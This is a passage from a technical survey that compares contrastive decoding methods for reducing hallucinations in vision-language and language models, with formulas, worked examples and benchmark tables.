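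A plausible guess also may not be the model's most natural response to a degraded image. If the picture is unreadable, "No" is a sensible answer to "Is there a fork in the image?" The noisy view then gives "No" a high logit because no fork is visible, regardless of the model's priors about forks and tables. Subtracting that logit pushes the final answer towards "Yes", even when there is no fork. For a captioning request, the equivalent response is to call the picture blurred or decline to describe it, and subtracting that does little to stop the model from mentioning a fork that isn't there.

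### Changing the instruction

Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) alters the instruction and leaves the image unchanged. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) place a misleading role, such as "You are a confused object detector", before the user's request. They designed the method for models like InstructBLIP, which connect the image encoder to the language model through a Q-Former, a small network that extracts different image features for different instructions. Adding the misleading role therefore changes the image features that reach the language model.

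On MSCOCO images, the misleading roles made InstructBLIP more likely to hallucinate common objects and objects that usually appear with a dining table. Wang and colleagues also tried encouraging roles, intended to make the model more confident, and these increased hallucination too, though less. The word "confused" therefore can't fully explain the effect. Part of it may come from putting any unfamiliar text before the request.

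Their formula also differs from VCD's. They compute $z_{\text{full}} - \lambda z_{\text{deg}}$, without the extra α on the full view, so the weights add up to 1 − λ instead of 1. When the two views agree, this rule shrinks every difference between the full-view logits. At λ = 0.5 it halves the differences, which is equivalent to a temperature of 2. At λ = 1 it makes all tokens that pass the plausibility cutoff equally likely.

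The degraded view still includes the whole image, so the subtraction can cancel true statements about it along with false ones. Huo and colleagues found that the misleading instruction, like noise, often left the right answer ranked first in yes-or-no tasks. In open-ended tasks, the instruction usually made models refuse to answer. The subtraction then mainly penalises the wording of a refusal, which the full view was unlikely to produce anyway. This effect might fade once the caption is under way, since both passes continue the same text, but the predictions of a model that is refusing to answer are poor evidence of which objects its prior would add.

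### Keeping only some of the image tokens

Huo and colleagues call the errors caused by noise "aimless", because the noise doesn't depend on the question or the scene. Their own method, self-introspective decoding (SID), is meant to keep the context that triggers the prior. The second pass begins with the complete image. After an early layer (the third in LLaVA-1.5), SID scores each image token by its attention weight, which measures how strongly the model draws on that token to predict the next word. It keeps a few of the lowest-scoring tokens and drops the others from the remaining layers.

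By that point the text tokens already contain some information about the scene, so the model's mistakes should still fit the scene. If the question is about a cup in the foreground, the remaining image tokens come mostly from the background. The program repeats the selection for every new word.

As a check, Huo and colleagues had the model answer yes-or-no questions from each group of tokens separately. It kept most of its normal performance with the high-scoring tokens, but its accuracy fell close to 50% with the low-scoring ones. The method therefore seems to remove most of the relevant evidence. But on balanced questions, a model is expected to score 50% whether it guesses from its prior, answers at random or always says "No", and only guessing from the prior would make a good degraded view.

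The second pass should also take less compute, because most of its layers process fewer tokens. Zhao and colleagues found no speedup in their own timings, where SID took 38.8 seconds per answer on average and ICD, which keeps the complete image, took 38.1. However, they did not hold answer length constant.

In *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, Woo, Kim and colleagues (2024) do the reverse. Their method, AvisC (attentional vision calibration), keeps the image tokens that receive the most attention and sets the others to zero. They noticed that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP concentrate their attention on a few image tokens even when every pixel is identical, so high attention doesn't always indicate useful content. They call these high-attention tokens "blind tokens". To find them, AvisC selects the layers that attend most to the image, averages each token's attention over those layers, and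 picks the tokens more than one standard deviation above the mean.

In tests by Woo and colleagues, zeroing the blind tokens hardly affected the model's predictions, while zeroing the rest often left "Yes" and "No" close to 50% each. They concluded that the low-attention tokens hold the details needed to recognise objects. This is nearly the opposite of what Huo and colleagues found, although both groups worked with LLaVA-1.5.

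The two results may be compatible. AvisC keeps only extreme outliers and SID keeps only the lowest-ranked tokens, so the most informative tokens could lie between them, with fairly high attention but not the highest. The methods also measure attention in different layers and remove tokens at different points. At the least, the disagreement shows that attention does not reliably indicate where the evidence is.

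AvisC has another problem if its degraded view really is close to 50:50, because subtracting it then only sharpens the full view's probabilities. Woo and colleagues use large weights (α), 2.5 for LLaVA-1.5 and 3 for InstructBLIP. At α = 2.5, an answer with a full-view probability of 70% rises to 95%, whether it is right or wrong. Woo and colleagues sample from the adjusted probabilities, so the sharpening alone could raise their scores.

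A related method, from *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (Tong, Xia and Zhou, 2025), uses features from the vision encoder's first layer as the degraded input and contrasts them with features from its last. First-layer features capture edges and colours but not whole objects, and LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated much more with them. However, the part of the model that passes features to the language model was never trained on first-layer features, so they may be as unfamiliar to the model as noise.

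### Masking the main object

Noise damages both the evidence and its surroundings, while masking is more selective. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) chooses the region to mask using DINO, a separate vision model trained on unlabelled images, whose attention tends to outline objects. The method averages DINO's last-layer attention and fills the most prominent region with the picture's mean colour. If the question is "Who's skateboarding?", the second pass receives the street without the boy, so answers that still score highly can't depend on seeing him.

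By default the mask covers 80% of the picture, which is a lot for a method meant to remove one object and keep its setting. The exact size hardly seems to matter. When Chen, Liu and Qiu varied it from 20% to 80%, F1 on POPE changed by no more than 0.6 points in any of the three versions of the test. Black and mean-colour fills did about equally well, and a blurred fill was at most 1.3 points worse. If the gain came from removing just the right evidence, the mask's size would probably matter more.

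The mask also doesn't depend on the question. If the question is about a small cup in the corner of a portrait, the program may cover the person and leave the cup. The evidence for the cup then cancels out because the cup appears in both views. Chen, Liu and Qiu acknowledge that the mask can cover too much or too little in cluttered scenes.

### Using a different picture

The second view can also be a normal photograph of something else, which avoids giving the model unfamiliar input. In *Making LVLMs Look Twice*, Manevich and Tsarfaty (2025) call their version contrastive decoding with contrast images (CoCI). For a question about the ripeness of an unripe banana, they would contrast the picture with one of a ripe banana. This cancels what the two pictures share and leaves mostly the difference in ripeness. A ripe pear would help less, and a bus could make the answer worse.

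They subtract probabilities instead of logits, and score each token by

$$\log\big(p_{\text{image}} - \alpha\, p_{\text{contrast}}\big).$$

In an invented example, the model gives "yellow" 50% and "green" 45% for the unripe banana, and 90% and 5% for the ripe one. At α = 0.5, the value commonly needed here for short answers, "yellow" drops to 0.05 and "green" only to 0.425, so "green" is chosen. A token's score can never exceed its original log-probability, so a nonsense token can't be chosen just because its ratio is enormous, as "NetMessage" was under the original two-model rule.

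A suitable contrast image is hard to find. The largest gains came from benchmarks that supply matched pairs. On NaturalBench, where a model must answer two questions correctly about both pictures in a pair, LLaVA-OneVision improved from 28.2% to 56.1%. But each question has different answers for the two pictures, so a model that answers "Yes" for both must be wrong about one. The subtraction makes the model more likely to give different answers. Some of the gain therefore comes from information that a user with a single photograph wouldn't have.

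When no ready-made pairs are available, Manevich and Tsarfaty search a photo collection for similar images. In one version, the model describes the five nearest matches, and the method uses the image whose description is closest to the original's. This raised the score only to 31.6%. A small classifier trained on part of NaturalBench reached 38.4%.

Lee and colleagues added evidence instead of removing it. For a question about a fork, they had an image editor insert a fork into the photograph. If a fork was already there, the edit should change little. If not, the edit makes "Yes" much more probable in the second view, so subtracting that view lowers the score for "Yes". This comes close to inducing the exact hallucination the method is meant to prevent. On POPE and MME, another yes-or-no benchmark, editing helped InstructBLIP more than any of their other views did, but on POPE it did little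 for LLaVA-1.5. The program must also know in advance which object to insert, which is easy for a direct question but hard for a caption.

*Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee and Song, 2025) introduces RVCD, which first drafts a caption for the photograph. It then runs an object detector on the photograph and treats any objects in the draft that the detector does not find as hallucinations. For each of them, RVCD retrieves an AI-generated picture of that object alone on a white background, and subtracts the resulting logits while it writes the final caption.

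Even these pictures evoke more than one object. Shown a lone fork, LLaVA-1.5 ranked "fork" first but also put words such as "knife" and "spoon" among its top predictions. Subtracting the fork could therefore remove a spoon that is really on the table. To compensate, Lee and Song add logits from pictures of the objects that the detector did confirm:

$$z_{\text{full}} + \alpha \sum_i \big(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{neg},i}\big) + b \sum_j \big(z_{\text{pos},j} - z_{\text{full}}\big)$$

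The first sum runs over the suspected hallucinations and the second over the confirmed objects, with its own weight $b$. With two suspected hallucinations and three confirmed objects, each token takes six passes instead of one. Much of the improvement must come from the detector, which identifies what to suppress, so a lower hallucination rate here is weak evidence about the effect of contrasting a model with its own prior. The pictures also cover the same list of words CHAIR uses for scoring, so the method has no picture for a hallucinated object outside that list.

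### Choosing between sound and vision

Models that process video with sound can hallucinate details of one based on the other, for example by reporting the sound of a hammer because a hammer is visible. What counts as evidence depends on the question, so *MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first asks the model whether it needs audio, video or both, and converts the logits of those three answers into weights. On 300 test questions about 100 videos, the weights matched the type of question well on average.

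For each token, the method combines four passes: one with sound and video, one with damaged video, one with damaged sound, and one with both damaged. If the model gives all the weight to audio, the combined logits are

$$2\,z_{\text{both}} + (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{sound}} + z_{\text{video}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{neither}},$$

where each subscript names what remains intact. The contrast now amplifies only what the sound adds, which suits a question about what can be heard. The visible hammer still has some influence, because the passes with intact video keep positive weights. Those weights also add up to 4, so when all four passes agree, the formula as published has the same effect as a temperature of 0.25. Chung and colleagues report improvements of 7.8% and 8.7% for two models on one benchmark of such errors, and 2.0% and 4.7% on another.

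### The constructions compared

The costs in this table are in addition to ordinary decoding.

| Degraded view | Evidence removed | Evidence left, which can cancel | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document (context-aware decoding) | The whole document | What the answer has already repeated | One pass per token, over a shorter input |
| No image (language-contrastive decoding) | The whole image | What the caption has already mentioned | One text-only pass per token |
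| Noisy image (VCD) | More of the picture with each noise step | Often enough to answer yes-or-no questions | One full pass per token |
| Misleading instruction (ICD) | None directly | The whole image, though its features may change | One full pass per token |
| Least-attended image tokens (SID) | High-attention tokens, after an early layer | Mostly background, plus what the early layers absorbed | One pass per token, with few image tokens in most layers |
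| Most-attended image tokens (AvisC) | All image tokens except the attention outliers | Apparently little | One full pass per token, plus the attention analysis |
| First-layer image features | Most information about whole objects | Edges and colours | One full pass per token |
| Masked main object | The most prominent 80% of the picture | Background and small objects outside the mask | One full pass per token, plus one DINO pass per image |
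| Similar image (CoCI) | Whatever differs between the two pictures | Whatever they share | One full pass per token, plus the search for an image |
| Single-object pictures (RVCD) | The whole original image | Real objects associated with the pictured one | A draft caption, an object detector, and one pass per retrieved picture for each token |
| Damaged sound, video or both (MAD) | Sound, video or both | Whichever remains intact | Three passes per token, plus one query about which input matters |

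## The amplification weight

Once a method has a degraded view, it still needs a value for α. Jiang and colleagues show what this choice does by writing every possible weight as a member of one "power family" of distributions:

$$q_\tau(y) \propto p_{\text{deg}}(y)^{1-\tau}\; p_{\text{full}}(y)^{\tau}, \qquad \tau = 1+\alpha$$

At τ = 0 the output follows the degraded view, which stands for the prior. At τ = 1, where α is 0, it follows the full view, as in ordinary decoding. Between these values both exponents are positive, and the output is a compromise between the prior and the evidence. Above 1 the exponent on the degraded view is negative, and the output moves further from the prior than the full view alone would take it. Jiang and colleagues call the range between 0 and 1 interpolation and the range above 1, which covers every positive α, extrapolation.

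Each range solves its own optimisation problem. Both problems measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Interpolation finds the distribution closest to the prior among all those within a distance ε of the full view:

$$\min_q\; D(q\,\|\,p_{\text{deg}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(q\,\|\,p_{\text{full}}) \le \varepsilon$$

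A smaller ε gives a τ closer to 1. Extrapolation solves the trade-off mentioned earlier, in which η is the credit for moving away from the degraded view:

$$\min_q\; D(q\,\|\,p_{\text{full}}) - \eta\, D(q\,\|\,p_{\text{deg}}), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

An α of 0.5 corresponds to η = 1/3 and an α of 3 to η = 3/4. As η approaches 1, the terms that keep the probability spread over several tokens cancel out. The best solution then puts all the probability on the token with the highest ratio, which is the ratio-only rule that would have chosen "NetMessage".

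### The reversal threshold

The log-odds of two tokens (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are the same as the lead of one over the other, which changes linearly with the weight:

$$\ell(\tau) = (1-\tau)\,\ell_{\text{deg}} + \tau\,\ell_{\text{full}}$$

The two tokens therefore swap places at

$$\tau^* = -\frac{\ell_{\text{deg}}}{\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{deg}}}$$

Jiang and colleagues asked four models for the capital of France. All four answered "Paris" without a document and "Lyon" with a document that falsely named Lyon as the capital. Suppose the log-odds of "Paris" over "Lyon" are +3 without the document and −1 with it. The threshold is then −3/(−1 − 3) = 0.75, which ordinary decoding already exceeds. At α = 1 the log-odds are −3 − 2 = −5, and the probability of "Lyon" relative to "Paris" rises from 73% to more than 99%.

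The prior may instead be wrong, with log-odds of −2 for the right answer, which a correct document raises to +1. The threshold is 2/3, and at α = 1 the log-odds are 2 + 2 = +4, so the right answer's probability rises from 73% to 98%. In both cases the subtraction makes the model more certain of the answer that was already most likely given the document.

This holds for any two tokens that the views rank in opposite orders, because their threshold always lies between 0 and 1. For the bananas, both views rank the tokens in the same order, and the threshold is above 1:

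| Right token and its rival | Log-odds, degraded view | Log-odds, full view | Threshold τ* | Log-odds at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" over "Lyon", false document | +3.0 | −1.0 | 0.75 | −5.0 |
| Wrong prior, correct document | −2.0 | +1.0 | 0.67 | +4.0 |
| "black" over "yellow", black banana | −2.2 | −0.2 | 1.10 | +1.8 |
| "yellow" over "green", yellow banana | +2.7 | +2.0 | 3.86 | +1.3 |

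The yellow banana's threshold corresponds to an α of about 2.9, where "green" overtakes "yellow". AvisC uses α = 3 for InstructBLIP. At that weight, greedy decoding would answer "green", since that token passes the plausibility cutoff.

Jiang and colleagues place such reversals of a correct shared answer far into the extrapolation range. That holds for the yellow banana, but the point of reversal depends on how much of the correct answer's lead in the degraded view remains in the full view. If the log-odds of the correct answer were +2.2 in the degraded view and +0.2 in the full view, the wrong answer would overtake it once α exceeded 0.1. These are the black banana's numbers with the signs reversed, so the same small weight that corrects the black banana's answer would make this one wrong.

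### Why answers become longer or shorter

The same straight line governs the choice between continuing and stopping. Write $\ell_{\text{full}}$ for the full-view log-odds of the most likely next word over the stop token, and Δ for the full-view log-odds minus the degraded-view log-odds. With weight α, the log-odds of continuing are

$$\ell_{\text{full}} + \alpha\Delta.$$

A positive Δ lengthens the answer and a negative Δ shortens it, which is the length distortion mentioned earlier. Suppose a model has written a complete and correct answer, and its log-odds of continuing are −0.5 with the document and −2 without it. Ordinary greedy decoding stops because −0.5 is negative. At α = 1 the log-odds become +1, so the model keeps writing.

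Jiang and colleagues found both effects. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama-3-8B answered "Sudan" at τ = 0.75, but at τ = 2 it copied a whole sentence about Sudan's pyramids from the document. Qwen2.5-7B instead cut answers short, turning "Greenland shark" into "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" into "Alexander". Jiang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's prior, which they say strongly favours the stop token. But their formula subtracts the prior, so a prior that favours stopping would make the model continue. Under this formula, answers can get shorter only where the document raises the stop token's probability relative to that of the next word.

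Mistral-7B failed differently, producing strings of underscores and scraps of website text that resemble the "NetMessage" problem. A plausibility cutoff, which context-aware decoding lacks, would probably have removed many of these. The cutoff would also limit changes in length, because a stop token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability could not end the text.

A caption can continue or stop after each sentence. If the log-odds of continuing are +1 each time, sampling produces 3.7 sentences on average. At +0.5, the average drops to 2.6. A modest Δ can therefore shorten captions by almost a third, which would probably lower CHAIR-S too.

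### Fixed weights

Shi and colleagues use α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for knowledge conflicts. When they varied the weight on three datasets, 0.5 beat ordinary decoding on all three, and larger values helped further only where the document contradicted the model's knowledge. This fits the idea that a stronger prior needs a stronger correction. For images, Leng and colleagues use α = 1 by default for all questions.

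The same α produces a smaller correction when the degraded view retains some of the evidence than when it retains none. Suppose a degraded view keeps a fraction r of what the evidence adds to each logit. The contrastive adjustment then contains only the remaining 1 − r, so α has the same effect as a weight of α(1 − r) would with a view that contained no evidence. For example, if a noisy picture keeps half the evidence, α = 1 has the effect of a weight of 0.5. A weight chosen for one degraded view therefore has to be adjusted to give the same correction with a view that keeps a different fraction of the evidence.

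Much smaller weights worked better in later tests on text. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *ADACAD*, tuned α for Llama-3-8B on five question-answering datasets, using 500 training questions from each. The tuned weight was 0.25 for three datasets and 0.5 for the other two. Average accuracy was 59.2% with the tuned weights, compared with 43.3% at α = 1. But ordinary greedy decoding, which is equivalent to α = 0, averaged 62.9% and beat the tuned subtraction on all five datasets.

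Jiang and colleagues varied τ over the whole range from 0 to 2. They first asked each model questions without a document to find out which answers it knew, and then supplied a correct or a false document. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B, with 400 questions in each column:

| τ | α | Prior wrong, document correct | Prior correct, document false | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
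| 0 | −1 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 31.3 | 12.5 | 85.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 73.0 | 3.5 | 87.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 77.5 | 0.5 | 73.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 58.5 | 0.3 | 60.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |

Below τ = 1, the results match the theory. As τ rises, more questions cross their thresholds, and the model abandons both wrong and correct priors. False documents have already done nearly all their damage at τ = 1, so a positive α can do little further harm in that column.

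Surprisingly, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 25.8% on the questions that the subtraction is meant for, where the prior is wrong and the document is right. It also fell between α = 0 and α = 1 for the other three models, from 59.5% to 21.8% for Llama-3-8B, from 91.3% to 70.5% for Mistral-7B and from 86.5% to 66.0% for Llama-2-13B. By the pairwise formula, a larger α can't displace an answer that a helpful document has already put first, so much of the loss must come from changes in length or from stray tokens, which exact matching counts as errors.

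That explanation would also help reconcile these numbers with Wang and colleagues' results on NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the answer in each document with a different name. Setting α = 1 raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy there from 47.8% to 77.9%. The two groups also report very different scores for ordinary greedy decoding on the same datasets, such as 85.7% and 54.4% for this model on TriviaQA, so their prompts, question samples or scoring must differ. A sweep of α can therefore measure how much an experiment penalizes run-on answers as much as how well the model uses the document.

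### A weight that grows with the caption

A constant α assumes that the model underuses the evidence equally at every token. Favero and colleagues doubt this for images. They had LLaVA caption MSCOCO photographs and compared its predictions with and without the image at each position, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. The average distance shrank as the captions grew, while the number of hallucinated objects rose. After about 30 tokens, the top token from the full view had an average rank close to 1 in the text-only pass, so the model was mostly producing the word it would have produced without the picture.

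Their method, M3ID (multi-modal mutual information decoding), therefore increases α as the caption grows. It uses the blend described earlier, in which a share g of the full-view prediction comes from an ideal model that uses the image properly. M3ID assumes that this share decays exponentially with the number of tokens t:

$$g_t = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t} = e^{\lambda t} - 1$$

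With the chosen λ of 0.02, α is 0.2 at the tenth token, 1 at the 35th, 1.7 at the 50th and 6.4 at the 100th. Only the confidence rule described earlier limits the effect of these large weights, by skipping the subtraction when the full view's top token has a probability above 0.3. When the threshold was set to 1, the subtraction almost always ran, and the captions became ungrammatical and then turned into apparently random tokens, some of them not English.

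Favero and colleagues picked λ by comparing CHAIR scores on 500 separate images. They also estimated it directly from the fading distance and got 0.016, close to the chosen value. This agreement is weaker support than it looks. Under the blend, the gap between the views is

$$\log p_{\text{full}} - \log p_{\text{deg}} = g_t\,(\log p_{\text{ideal}} - \log p_{\text{deg}}).$$

The gap can shrink because $g_t$ has fallen, meaning the model is neglecting the image, or because the caption already contains the relevant information, as in the kitchen example. λ is estimated as if all of the shrinkage came from neglect. The rise in hallucinations may also occur because captions tend to name the obvious objects first and the doubtful ones later.

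The caption results compare M3ID with ordinary sampling and with a constant-weight subtraction that also omits the image. Each cell gives CHAIR-S, followed by the percentage of annotated objects that the captions mention:

| Model and request | Ordinary sampling | Constant weight | M3ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, "Describe the image" | 17.5 / 53.3 | 14.8 / 55.2 | 13.8 / 55.1 |
| LLaVA 13B, "Describe the image" | 18.5 / 55.2 | 14.5 / 54.7 | 13.2 / 54.0 |
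| LLaVA 7B, "in detail" | 35.6 / 71.1 | 33.7 / 69.9 | 28.8 / 67.4 |
| LLaVA 13B, "in detail" | 31.8 / 67.0 | 28.7 / 68.2 | 27.5 / 68.2 |

In three of the four rows, the constant weight achieves most of the reduction. A growing weight should help most in long captions, and for the 7B model it did, although the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects present. For the 13B model, the extra gain in long captions was 1.2 points, and repeated runs of M3ID had a standard deviation of 0.8. The constant-weight method also used a plausibility cutoff instead of the confidence rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of increasing the weight.

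Varying λ shows how too strong a correction fails. These results are for the 7B model with short captions:

| λ | α at the 50th token | CHAIR-S | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0 | 17.8 | 53.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 17.4 | 53.7% |
| 0.02 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 55.0% |
| 0.03 | 3.5 | 14.7 | 52.0% |
| 0.1 | 147 | 16.3 | 45.5% |

Beyond λ = 0.02, hallucinations increase again and the captions omit more real objects. Favero and colleagues call this overcompensation. In one of their examples, a photograph shows a man with a dog on a leash, and the strongly corrected caption leaves out the man. Once the caption mentions a leash, the text alone predicts a person, so the picture adds little to the probability of that word and the subtraction penalizes it.

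They also tested M3ID on POPE, where the answer is a single word, so the image's influence has no time to fade during the answer. They therefore counted the roughly ten tokens of question text between the image and the answer, which gives an α of about 0.2 at λ = 0.02. Accuracy rose from 64.9% to 70.3% for the 7B model and from 63.8% to 77.5% for the 13B model, though another table in the paper swaps the two improved scores. The share of "yes" answers fell from 84% to 73% and from 84% to 62%, respectively. A general shift towards "no" could account for much of the gain in accuracy.

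Favero and colleagues also used M3ID to produce training data. They trained LLaVA on 10,000 pairs of captions to prefer the caption produced with M3ID over one that the model had continued without the image. This lowered CHAIR-S on short captions only slightly further, to 13.5 for the 7B model and 12.6 for the 13B model, but raised POPE accuracy to 74.4% and 79.2%.

### Weights that respond to disagreement

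For text, several methods set the weight for each token by comparing the model's predictions from the intact and degraded inputs. Wang and colleagues argue that a constant α intervenes too much when the document and the model agree. They measured how much context-aware decoding reordered the 20 most likely tokens on NQ-Swap, where the document conflicts with the model's answer, and on questions whose documents they had altered to match that answer. The rank correlation with ordinary decoding was 0.56 on NQ-Swap and 0.57 on the altered set, so the subtraction reordered tokens about as much without a conflict as with one.

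Their method, AdaCAD, sets α to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two views:

$$\alpha_t = \tfrac12 D(p_{\text{deg}}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D(p_{\text{full}}\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p_{\text{deg}}+p_{\text{full}})$$

With logarithms to base 2, this runs from 0 for identical views to 1 for views with no overlap. The highest α within an answer averaged 0.45 on the conflicting documents and 0.28 on the matching ones. For summaries, Wang and colleagues set a minimum α of 0.3, because the two views barely differ over the generic opening words. AdaCAD assumes that the more the views differ, the more the output should rely on the document.

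Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, try to detect the tokens that are in conflict. They start from the observation that the entropy of a model's predictions usually stays within a narrow band as it writes. If a document matches what the model knows, they argue, a token's surprise in the full view, $-\log p_{\text{full}}(y)$, should stay close to the entropy of the degraded view, $H_{\text{deg}}$. Their method, COIECD, converts the differences into a distribution:

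$$p_\delta(y) = \text{softmax}\big[-\log p_{\text{full}}(y) - H_{\text{deg}}\big]$$

A token counts as non-conflicting if its value lies between 1/λ times the smallest value and λ times the largest. Here λ is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to M3ID's decay rate. If only one token falls below the lower bound, the method drops that bound. The scores are then

$$\begin{aligned}\text{non-conflicting:}\quad & \log p_{\text{deg}} + \alpha(\log p_{\text{full}} - \log p_{\text{deg}})\\ \text{conflicting:}\quad & \log p_{\text{full}} + \alpha(\log p_{\text{full}} - \log p_{\text{deg}})\end{aligned}$$

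Yuan and colleagues chose λ = 0.25 and α = 1 after a sweep on one dataset. At α = 1, the score for non-conflicting tokens reduces to $\log p_{\text{full}}$, as in ordinary decoding, and conflicting tokens get the usual subtraction.

The test for conflict depends only on the full view, because $H_{\text{deg}}$ is the same for every token and cancels in the softmax, leaving $p_\delta$ proportional to $1/p_{\text{full}}$. The lower bound flags every token with more than a quarter of the top token's full-view probability, provided at least two tokens meet that threshold. The upper bound flags only tokens close to the least probable one in the vocabulary and has little effect. In one test, removing the upper bound lowered exact matches from 46.2% to 46.1%, while removing the lower bound lowered them to 44.1%, near the 43.8% of ordinary sampling.

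COIECD therefore treats uncertainty in the full view as a sign of conflict. It would not subtract in the yellow banana example, since "green" has much less than a quarter of the probability of "yellow". But it would subtract at any step where two words fit equally well, even if the tie has nothing to do with the document.

CoCoA, from Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), combines three signals. Two of them measure conflict: the Rényi divergence R, which is more sensitive than the Jensen–Shannon divergence to differences among improbable tokens, and the entropy gap ΔH, which is the degraded view's entropy minus the full view's. The third is the margin m between the full view's two most probable tokens. With order 0.5 for the Rényi divergence, the published formulas are

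$$R = -2\log\sum_y \sqrt{p_{\text{deg}}(y)\,p_{\text{full}}(y)}, \qquad s = \sigma(R + \Delta H), \qquad \tau = \sigma\Big(5\log m + \log\tfrac{1-s}{s}\Big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. (A negligible constant in s is left out here.) The stated aim is to trust the document more when the conflict is large and the document's prediction is confident. But in the printed formula a larger conflict score s lowers τ, which moves the output towards the prior. τ also can't exceed 1, so the printed rule never amplifies the document.

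Jiang and colleagues found that the public code instead fixes the mixing weight at 0.5 and adds a full contrastive adjustment, which gives τ = 1.5 at every token. This is the same as context-aware decoding with a constant α of 0.5. In their tests, the two methods had identical scores on Llama-2-13B but differed widely on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, so this description may not apply to every run. Khandelwal and colleagues credit the adaptive weight with a 17-point accuracy gain on NQ-Swap, but it is unclear which formula produced that gain.

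AdaCAD and COIECD never give the prior more influence than ordinary decoding does. Jiang and colleagues' own method, adaptive regime routing (ARR), can do so. It compares the top probability in each view and takes the more confident view as the more trustworthy one. The size of the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here called JSD and scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\tau = \begin{cases}1 + \text{JSD} & \text{if } \max p_{\text{full}} > \max p_{\text{deg}}\\ 1 - \text{JSD} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

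On questions with false documents, ARR raised exact matches from below 6% to between 16% and 33%. However, if the views disagree strongly but are almost equally confident, a tiny change in either view can move τ from 0.6 to 1.4.

Applying each rule to the same invented cases shows how its assumption can hurt the result. Each case has only two candidate tokens, and the numbers are the log-odds of the right answer, so greedy decoding answers correctly when the number is positive. The column headings give the log-odds first without the document, then with it.

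| Rule | Prior right (+3), document wrong (−1) | Prior wrong (−3), document right (+1) | Prior wrong (−2), document right (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | −1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Constant α = 1 | −5.0 | +5.0 | +4.0 |
| AdaCAD | −2.6 | +2.6 | +1.9 |
| COIECD | −5.0 | +5.0 | +4.0 |
| CoCoA, printed formula | +2.9 | −2.9 | −2.0 |
| CoCoA, public code | −3.0 | +3.0 | +2.5 |
| ARR | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.1 |

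The "prior right" column and the −3 column always mirror each other because they contain the same two distributions with the labels "right" and "wrong" exchanged. A rule that uses only the probabilities therefore cannot produce the correct answer in both. ARR restores the prior's answer in both columns, which is right in the first and wrong in the second. Whether this helps overall depends on how often a confident prior is correct and how often the documents are false, and a decoding rule would need to get both rates from a source other than the logits.

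## Text tasks: following a document against the model's own knowledge

In the earliest tests of context-aware decoding, Shi and colleagues used two question sets in which the answer in the prompt conflicts with what a model has probably learned. The answer in the prompt always counted as correct, whether or not it was true.

NQ-Swap is built from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real Google queries paired with Wikipedia passages that answer them. Its makers replaced the answer in each passage with a different one. In an example from Wang and colleagues, who developed AdaCAD, the passage is about the fourth season of *Chicago Fire*, which had 23 episodes. The altered passage gives 10, and only "10" counts as correct. In MemoTrap, the model must complete a well-known proverb with the wrong ending. In one item, the instruction is to write a quote that ends in the word "early", and the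 text to continue is "Better late than". With the degraded input, which keeps the proverb but not the instruction, the model should strongly favour "never".

The table gives Shi and colleagues' exact-match scores for greedy decoding without the subtraction and with it at α = 1. The whole answer must match the reference, so a longer sentence that contains the right name scores zero.

| Model | MemoTrap | NQ-Swap | Ordinary NQ |
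|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 28.4 → 41.0 | 14.7 → 29.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 37.1 → 57.3 | 16.1 → 36.8 | 22.8 → 32.1 |
| LLaMA-30B | 25.8 → 50.6 | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 82.0 → 88.7 | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 |

Sharpening can't explain these large gains because it doesn't change which token greedy decoding picks. The exception is FLAN-T5, the only model in the table with instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses. FLAN-T5 already took most of its answers from the passage, so the subtraction had little to correct, and it lowered the model's score on ordinary NQ by three points. Shi and colleagues attribute that loss to FLAN-T5's training, which included NQ.

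LLaMA-30B matched the reference answer on only 23.8% of ordinary NQ questions, even with a correct passage in the prompt. Its own knowledge seems unlikely to have contradicted most of the passages. A model without instruction tuning may well find the answer but put it in the wrong form or keep writing after it. Some of the improvement on NQ-Swap could therefore come from better-formed answers, though we can't tell how much from the published scores.

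Shi and colleagues also report that the gain on both conflict sets grows with model size, which they take as a sign that larger models rely more on prior knowledge. Their results for the two largest OPT models only partly fit this trend, since the gain on NQ-Swap fell from 18.1 points for the 13-billion-parameter model to 14.3 for the 30-billion-parameter one.

### Summaries and long answers

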